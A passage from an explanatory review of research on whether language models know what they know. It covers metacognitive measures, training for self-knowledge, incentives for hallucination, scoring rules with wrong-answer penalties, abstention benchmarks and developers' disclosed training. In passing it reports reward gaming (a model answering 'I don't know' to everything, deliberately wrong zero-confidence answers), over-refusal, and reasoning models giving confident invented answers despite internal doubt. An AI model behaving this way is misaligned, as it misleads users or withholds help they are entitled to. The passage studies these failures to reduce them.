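The first share is one minus the omission rate, and the second is the illusion rate. A *d*′ of zero means the judgments carry no information, and the researchers treat 1 as moderate. Of the three commercial models they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement (91%) but the lowest *d*′ (0.68), because it said "yes" 96% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95. Unlike meta-*d*′, *d*′ doesn't correct for how much a model knows, so comparisons between models of very different ability are unreliable.

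The training method, called an evolution strategy, works by trial and error:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a little random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Put 256 questions to each copy in both forms. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one point for a correct judgment of whether it knows the answer.
3. Change the original model's parameters by a weighted average of the noise, giving positive weight to copies that scored above average and negative weight to those below.
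4. Repeat 750 times.

The reward includes a point for a right answer to prevent cheating. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the judgment, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and to say each time that it didn't know, which made all its judgments correct. Rewarding only right answers hardly improved *d*′.

The table gives results on TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions.

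| Model | *d*′ before | *d*′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |

The training greatly improved *d*′ for models that started low and barely improved it for the best one. All six models ended between 0.89 and 1.02, despite large differences in size and starting point. Fu and colleagues' reported illusion and omission rates for Qwen2.5-7B imply that its *d*′ rose from about 0.69 to 1.07 on trivia questions. The two methods seem to reach a similar level, although the prompts and test questions differed.

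For Qwen2.5 1.5B, other ways of training on the same task raised *d*′ less. Ordinary fine-tuning on "yes" and "no" labels, which resembles P(IK) training, raised it to 0.40, and the better of two reinforcement-learning methods raised it to 0.70. Training for calibration cut the 3-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised *d*′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. The model's overall level of confidence was then almost exactly right, but it was still poor at telling which questions it could answer.

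### Whether the labels teach self-knowledge

Both methods train on labels showing whether the model was right, and Park and colleagues warn that a model can learn shortcuts from such labels. It may learn how to respond to one wording of the prompt, or that it does better on trivia about actors than on historical events. It may also learn to say "no" to questions that look difficult, which would make it more reliable without giving it any knowledge of itself.

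They tested for the first shortcut with a prompt they had never used in training, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model either answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong on 78% of questions, up from 60%. This is encouraging, but the measure is the kind of simple agreement that they had called misleading. To check for habits specific to TriviaQA, they used three other sets of factual questions, and *d*′ rose on all of them. It also rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, usually by less. None of these tests rules out a general sense of difficulty, because an obscure question is likely to be obscure in any collection or language.

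Their best test used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of the questions, then trained its judgment only on TriviaQA. Its *d*′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was not relying on familiarity, because it can't have seen these events before the experiment. But it may have become familiar with some of the questions while learning their answers. Its accuracy of about 51% suggests that the test included both the questions it had been taught and those it hadn't. If so, the model could have scored well just by recognising the questions it had been taught. The result still shows that the judgment can extend to new facts without being trained on them.

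The changing labels used by Fu and colleagues discourage reliance on difficulty more directly, since *Pride and Prejudice* is equally hard to attribute before and after the update. But the original model already answered 68% of the training questions correctly, and after the first stage it answered 97%. Nearly all the labels that changed went from "no" to "yes", so the adapter could fit many of them by detecting that an update had happened. A small separate experiment gives some sign of this. The researchers applied one trained judgment to successive copies of a model as it learned, and the judgment's illusion rate grew in later copies on held-out questions, whose answers the update had not taught. If the judgment had tracked each fact separately, it should not have given "yes" more often on the held-out questions that the model got wrong.

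The trained judgment also responds to cues that have little to do with knowledge. Putting unrelated words before a question cut the average *J* from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Adding false sentences on the right subject raised *J* to 0.77 and slightly lowered accuracy, while true sentences raised *J* to 0.68. Fu and colleagues also collected 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. *J* averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most, but 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one. Koriat's students likewise felt sure when a wrong answer came readily to mind. The researchers did not repeat these tests on the model before its judgment training, so they can't say whether the training created this sensitivity.

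Neither team repeated Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 test of whether a different model trained on the same labels predicts just as well. Related research suggests that it often would. Xiao and colleagues found that a model's trained ability to predict correctness transferred better to other models than to other sets of questions. We would expect the opposite if the model had learned about itself, because self-knowledge should apply to new subjects but not to other models.

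Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states on factual questions where models disagree. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if the model has to look up a fact before its hidden states can show whether it succeeded. Training on correctness labels could therefore teach a model to use some information about itself, but the easiest way to fit most of the labels is to learn which questions are hard. That shortcut would work well enough until an update taught the model the answers to hard questions.

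## Rewarding an admission of ignorance in training

A model may be able to tell which questions it will probably get wrong and still guess at them, because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why hallucinations persist. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

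Their argument has five steps:

1. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text.
2. Imitation produces errors about rare facts that follow no pattern, even if everything in the training text is true.
3. Post-training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but most of the popular tests for comparing models give that reply no more credit than a wrong answer.
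4. On such tests, a guess can gain points and can never lose any.
5. Developers tune and select models to do well on these tests, so the models keep guessing.

### Errors that come from imitating text

A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will lack a fact like this, using Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed.

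Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, the next statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model that imitates the source will give dates for such people as often as the source does, but it can only guess them, so it should be wrong at least about 20% of the time. The model may have memorised the dates of the people mentioned once. Their number only indicates how many people are missing from the text. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms, and in this example it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

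This follows from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of texts, half of them valid ones from the training source and half random errors. We sort the pile using the model's own probabilities, accepting a text as valid if its probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of possible valid texts, then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

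The last term, *δ*, is the difference between how often the source and the model produce texts above the cut-off. The formula holds because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors in writing. If we accept a false text, the model has given it a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. If we reject a valid text, the model has given it a low probability, and the probability that valid texts lose goes to other texts, most of which are false. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. After the first stage of training, *δ* should also be small, since otherwise the model could lower its training penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

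Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never errs must be badly calibrated, but their measure of miscalibration, *δ*, compares the model's text with the text it was trained on. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will use the phrase more often than it appears in the training text, which raises *δ*. The model's confidence in the answers it does give can still match its accuracy exactly, so admitting ignorance doesn't conflict with calibration as psychologists use the word.

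Hallucinations are therefore not inevitable once a model does more than imitate its training text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Not all errors come from rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

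The theory makes strong assumptions about truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, counts any statement the training source could produce as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows for true statements outside the source, but it assumes that the source contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and the researchers expect them to make hallucination worse.

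### Tests that favour guessing

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model's accuracy is higher, at 70% to the first's 60%, although it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, had a language model grade replies on a scale, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a passable reply containing a hallucination.

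The effect can change the ranking of real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

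### A price for wrong answers

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, and some American and Indian entrance exams have done so. To make answering worthwhile only when confidence is above some threshold *t*, a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" should earn nothing, and a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*). If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

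*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value of answering at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, and the second is the rule from the shekel experiment. The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example above would score 60 and the guessing model would score 70 − 90 = −20.

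Penalties like these had already appeared in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that does well under one penalty will do badly under another, and developers will disagree about which is fair. The second is to add penalties to the established tests, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

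### Objections to the argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, so better accuracy alone won't solve the problem. More accurate models would have less to guess about, but some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

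The threshold is arbitrary, and the right one varies with the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that an arbitrary threshold works if it is given to the model, because the same model can then do well at every threshold. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats small and large errors alike, and doesn't fit a biography with one false sentence or a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn".

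A more serious difficulty is that penalties reward a model for acting on its confidence but can't make that confidence informative. The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues cites experiments in which models hallucinated with high certainty across many tasks. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give that answer when the confidence threshold is 0.9, much as Koriat's students would have lost money on the misleading questions. Still, unlike scoring on accuracy alone, the penalty gives developers a reason to look for such errors.

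The last step, from public tests to training, is the least documented. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use the scores to choose data and methods as well as finished models, but they don't measure how much this contributes to guessing. Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence.

### Training a model to refuse

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) describes an early method for teaching refusals by example. The researchers first identified the training questions a model answered wrongly. They then fine-tuned the model on the whole training set, with an expression of ignorance as the target for questions beyond its knowledge. They report that the model got better both at answering questions it knew and at declining the rest. Refusing also carried over to other tasks, and they called it a "meta-skill". As with P(IK), the model may have learned to recognise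 hard questions in general, which would also transfer.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies this kind of training to models that receive search results along with the question. A model that can't answer from memory may be able to answer from a good document, so the researchers also tried training with documents in the prompt. They then trained the model to refuse only when it still lacked the answer with the documents.

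Training on refusals can make a model decline questions it could have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 obscure questions right but can't detect any difference between those 30 and the rest. The training set then has 70 examples of "I don't know" and 30 of answers. On new questions of the same kind, a model that has learned these proportions gives "I don't know" a probability of 70%. If it always gives the most likely reply, it declines every question and loses all 30 right answers. If it samples replies according to their probabilities, it loses about 21 of them.

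Whether this is too cautious depends on the penalty for an error. At a 30% chance of being right, declining is better if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.43 points. But labels of this kind fix the threshold for answering at about one half, and the user can't change it by saying a guess is welcome.

A reward can penalise needless refusals as well as wrong answers, as Fu and colleagues' did. But training a model to judge what it knows can make its answers less accurate. When Fu and colleagues trained only the judgment, their smallest model's accuracy fell from 20% to 6%, though none of the larger models lost accuracy.

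### Rewarding both the answer and the confidence

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This has the same flaw as a test without penalties. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model also had to state its confidence accurately. Let *a* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the confidence the model states. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

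*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

Because *a* is 0 or 1, *a*² equals *a*, and the reward simplifies to 2*qa* − *q*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

2*qp* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

This is largest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. An answer with a 20% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.04.

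This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. An equivalent way to set a threshold *t* is to give 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for declining and none for a wrong answer. If a model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *qa* + (1 − *q*²)/2, where *a* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2*qa* − *q*², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training with a single threshold only teaches a model to judge whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below that threshold, whereas the Brier penalty in effect tests the model at every threshold at once.

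Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, would not work here. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the model states its true probability, correctness minus this penalty has an expected value of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The table compares the two rewards.

| True chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier penalty | Expected reward with logarithmic penalty |
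|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct loses 0.19 on average. It can avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana" for the capital of Australia, and stating 0% confidence. This scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

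Making right answers worth more shrinks this range but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even if a right answer were worth 5 points, an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right would still score lower on average than a deliberately wrong one. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for a right answer is enough to ensure that the answer more likely to be right scores higher on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

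### Results of the combined reward

The derivation shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not that training will produce it. Damani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, including both, one or neither of the two needed. After its reasoning and answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a number for its confidence. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions and tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets, including trivia, science and maths. For comparison, they trained a second model as a classifier to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for being right.

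| Test and training method | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets: original model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
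| Reward for right answers only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Combined reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for right answers got 37% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, with an AUROC no better than chance. It would have the same calibration error and AUROC if it stated 100% confidence every time. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

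Much of that improvement came from lowering the overall level of confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than the trained model's 0.21. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the other model's answers separated right from wrong slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Some of the trained model's success may have come from noticing that a paragraph was missing, which any careful reader could do. The results on the other six sets are more impressive, because the model had not trained on them and its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probability. Its calibration error there was still high, at 0.21.

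The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the other model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A second experiment, with 15,000 maths problems, gave a less favourable result. Accuracy was again almost the same with either reward (72.7% and 72.9%), and the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. But the separate classifier was just as well calibrated and better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The model matched the classifier only after it was trained on 500 uncertainty analyses, mostly generated by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. This extra training also lowered the model's accuracy on subjects other than maths to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

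The trained models' confidence levels could also be inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives over several attempts should total at most 100%. After training on HotpotQA, the totals were close to 100% on that dataset but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

A model that states low confidence must still either answer or abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice in 20 models, using 20 sets of questions that include more than 35,000 nobody could answer properly as asked. Some rest on a false premise, some concern matters nobody knows, and some leave out necessary information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The Meta researchers also made new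 questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems. They mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should have, counting both "I don't know" and pointing out what was missing as abstaining.

Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. When given longer to reason, one of the two, s1.1, solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

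The Tülu models are better evidence about the effect of rewards, because their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Learning from examples and from human preferences made the models better at abstaining in most situations, though not when the question lacked necessary information. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made them worse at abstaining, as one would expect if rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess.

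The reasoning models often detected the problem, but they expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which were definite and sometimes relied on made-up details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but don't report this in their answers. In psychologists' terms, their monitoring was better than their control. Consistent with this, a prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

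These results are better evidence of whether models decline to answer than of whether they know what they know. Anyone can see that the dog's weight is missing, even without knowing anything about prednisone. The scores also depend on another language model's judgment of whether a reply counted as abstention, which agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.

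### Newer models under a penalty

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested four more recent models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule after each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. All four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points and when it was 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with the 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

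The researchers then added a check in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. Without a stated rule, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject it. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch a false answer that the model repeats.

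Models with similar general ability can differ greatly in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for three later models, since superseded, on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 37% wrong and declined only 6%. Deducting 1 point for each wrong answer would give it a score of about 20 out of 100, and deducting 3 points would give it about −54. The site's accuracy figures for the other two models are too unreliable for the same calculation. They are approximate and may be mistaken, since they match the models' scores on a different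 index in the same table.

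## Whether these findings changed how developers train their models

Psychology could have affected the training of commercial models indirectly, if it influenced researchers who study models' confidence and their findings then influenced developers. Each step needs its own evidence, because a developer could adopt a method that those researchers got from somewhere other than psychology.

Companies disclose little about post-training, so the evidence is uneven. The strongest evidence is a published training recipe that cites the research. A recipe that uses the same method without citing the research is weaker evidence, because two teams can have the same idea independently. A stated aim or a published test is weaker still if the company discloses no training step. A company that measures hallucination presumably tries to reduce it, but the measurement doesn't show which training methods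 it uses.

### Llama 3's refusals

The clearest example is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of models that anyone can download. Meta's researchers approach factual accuracy on the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. They cite Mielke and colleagues, who trained BlenderBot to hedge, and a 2024 paper in which Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more after fine-tuning had taught them new facts.

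Meta's researchers created their training examples as follows:

1. They took a snippet of text from the data used in the first stage of training.
2. They prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
3. They sampled several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Llama 3 judged whether each answer was correct, using the snippet as the answer key.
5. Llama 3 also judged how informative each answer was.
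6. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to serve as the training example.

The fifth step matters because a vague answer, such as "The town was founded long ago", isn't a hallucination. The refusals are meant to replace answers that are both specific and false.

How cautious this makes a model depends on what counts as "consistently" wrong. Meta doesn't give the number of samples or the cut-off. The table shows how often a question would get a refusal if Meta took ten answers to each question and required all ten to be wrong.

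| Model's chance of answering correctly | Chance that all ten answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% |

Under this rule, a question would be more likely than not to be labeled for refusal only if the model had less than about a 7% chance of answering it correctly. When refusal training labels each question by whether a single answer was wrong, that threshold is 50%. Meta's approach would therefore lose few right answers, but the model would keep guessing at questions it usually gets wrong.

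Llama 3's procedure has more in common with P(IK) training than with BlenderBot's. In both Llama 3's procedure and P(IK) training, researchers sample a model's answers, grade them and use the grades as training labels. But P(IK) training teaches a model to estimate its chance of success, while Meta's researchers trained Llama 3 only to answer or refuse. In psychologists' terms, they trained control without asking the model to judge its own knowledge. Their phrase "know what it knows" closely resembles the title of Kadavath and colleagues' paper, but they don't cite that paper for the procedure.

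BlenderBot had a separate network to estimate whether an answer was right, and special tokens to change the wording. Llama 3's recipe uses neither, so the citation of Mielke and colleagues shows that Meta's researchers had the same aim, but not that they copied the method. The citation is still the most direct connection between this research and the training of a widely used model.

Like P(IK) training, the procedure has no equivalent of Hart's recognition test. The snippet comes from Llama 3's training data, so a wrong answer may mean that the model did not store the fact or that it could not retrieve it when asked. Meta's researchers did not need to distinguish these cases, because the user gets a false answer either way.

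The researchers acknowledge that some of the training text they used as an answer key is wrong, so they also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Meta does not report how much the refusals alone reduced hallucination. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in Meta's report, later declined only 4% of multiple-choice questions under a prompt that urged caution. This doesn't show that the training failed, because Meta trained the model on questions without answer options, and declining those is a different task.

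### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the company knew post-training could damage calibration. On part of the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Kadavath and colleagues had found similar damage in Anthropic's models the year before. OpenAI did not publish a training step to repair the calibration.

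To reduce hallucination in GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as false, gathered human comparisons of possible replies, and used the comparisons to train the reward model, a program that scores replies during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding such errors. This method rewards replies that people judge to be true and doesn't require measuring what the model knows.

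John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, argued for measuring what a model has learned in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. If a person writing the training answers includes a fact the model hasn't learned, training on that answer teaches the model to state things it has no basis for. If the person writes "I don't know" for a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold knowledge. The person can't see what the model has learned, so even honest examples can cause either problem.

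Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it scores the model's own answers. Under his scheme, a confident right answer earns the most and a hedged right answer somewhat less. Admitting ignorance earns more than a wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer earns the least. He argued that this could work because a model that has learned to predict text already has some measure of its own uncertainty. That premise comes from how the first stage of training scores predictions and doesn't depend on any theory of human memory.

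The talk explains how someone closely involved in ChatGPT's training thought about the problem, but it does not describe how any released model was trained. Two years later, OpenAI published results that look like the effect of such training. Its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives SimpleQA results for o4-mini and a small GPT-5 model. The score in the last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

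| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

OpenAI had also said that reducing factual hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training. That statement and the rise in declined questions are good evidence that OpenAI changed the model's behaviour on purpose. They don't show which research it drew on, or whether it used a penalty for wrong answers, examples of refusals or something else.

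The change did not carry over to every later model. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026, seven months after OpenAI's researchers argued for rewarding admissions of ignorance. Karo Zieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, calls it the worst of the leading models for citation work because of its 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that OpenAI also found more overconfident answers than before in its own tests on chats resembling real use. OpenAI suspected that its detector was wrongly flagging more of the new model's replies, and planned to investigate.

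OpenAI again used replies that users had flagged when it evaluated its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

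Choosing conversations this way can favour a new model. Suppose two models each make errors in ten out of 100 conversations, and both make errors in five of the same ones. On a test made of the older model's ten failures, the older model fails all ten and the newer one only five, although they are equally reliable overall. How much this affected the comparison depends on how many of the conversations came from Sol rather than earlier models.

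The test also can't show whether Astra knows what it knows. Astra could make fewer errors because it has learned more facts, because it checks its answers, or because it declines more questions. In its section on hallucinations, OpenAI gives no measure of calibration or of how often Astra declined to answer. OpenAI also describes Astra's training only in general terms, saying that reinforcement learning teaches the model to refine its reasoning, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

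In a more revealing test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's final message failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra's. Detecting a missing tool is much easier for a model than detecting that it lacks a fact. But the model must then report the problem instead of inventing a result, and many models fail to do that when they lack an answer.

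### Anthropic's aims and tests

Anthropic explicitly states calibration as an aim. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to hold beliefs with the confidence that the evidence supports, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. These requests correspond to the two standards for stated confidence, that it should match both the model's accuracy and its internal confidence.

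Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and says that Claude draws on it to write training examples and rank possible replies. Some of this training presumably affects how Claude expresses doubt. But Anthropic hasn't published whether or how it checks what Claude knows when it creates these examples. A copy of Claude ranking replies may favor one that sounds suitably modest, even if that modesty has little to do with the chance that the answer is right.

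Anthropic's researchers had this aim before the company wrote its current constitution. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues said they would eventually like to train models to express calibrated confidence in long, conversational replies, and they hoped their findings would lay the groundwork for training more honest models. Anthropic later adopted the aim, which suggests that its own study had some influence, but no published description of its training methods connects the two.

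Research on Claude's internal workings provides indirect evidence about how Anthropic trained it. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default in the chat format but guessed without it, so post-training must have taught it to decline, whatever examples or rewards Anthropic used.

The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models show what it measures. The Claude Opus 4.5 card has a chapter on honesty, with tests that use factual questions and questions based on false premises. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added tests of factual honesty in several languages and a section on human feedback. A third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, lists calibration as part of honesty and describes it partly as not guessing when confidence is low. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The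 summary also calls honesty a core training objective, which states an aim but not how Anthropic trains for it.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A developer that tracks these scores from model to model has a reason to train for them, so the chapters are better evidence than a single announcement would be. But they do not establish what changed between the two models.

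System cards commonly report how often a model refuses harmless requests, a measurement that is easy to confuse with abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely refused such requests. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse them. These tests use requests that could look dangerous, such as a question about a medicine that is also a poison. A model could pass them perfectly and still guess whenever someone asked for an obscure person's birthday.

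### An outside test that penalises guessing

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so independent tests are a useful check. In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues called for penalizing wrong answers, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for declining to answer, as in the shekel experiment.

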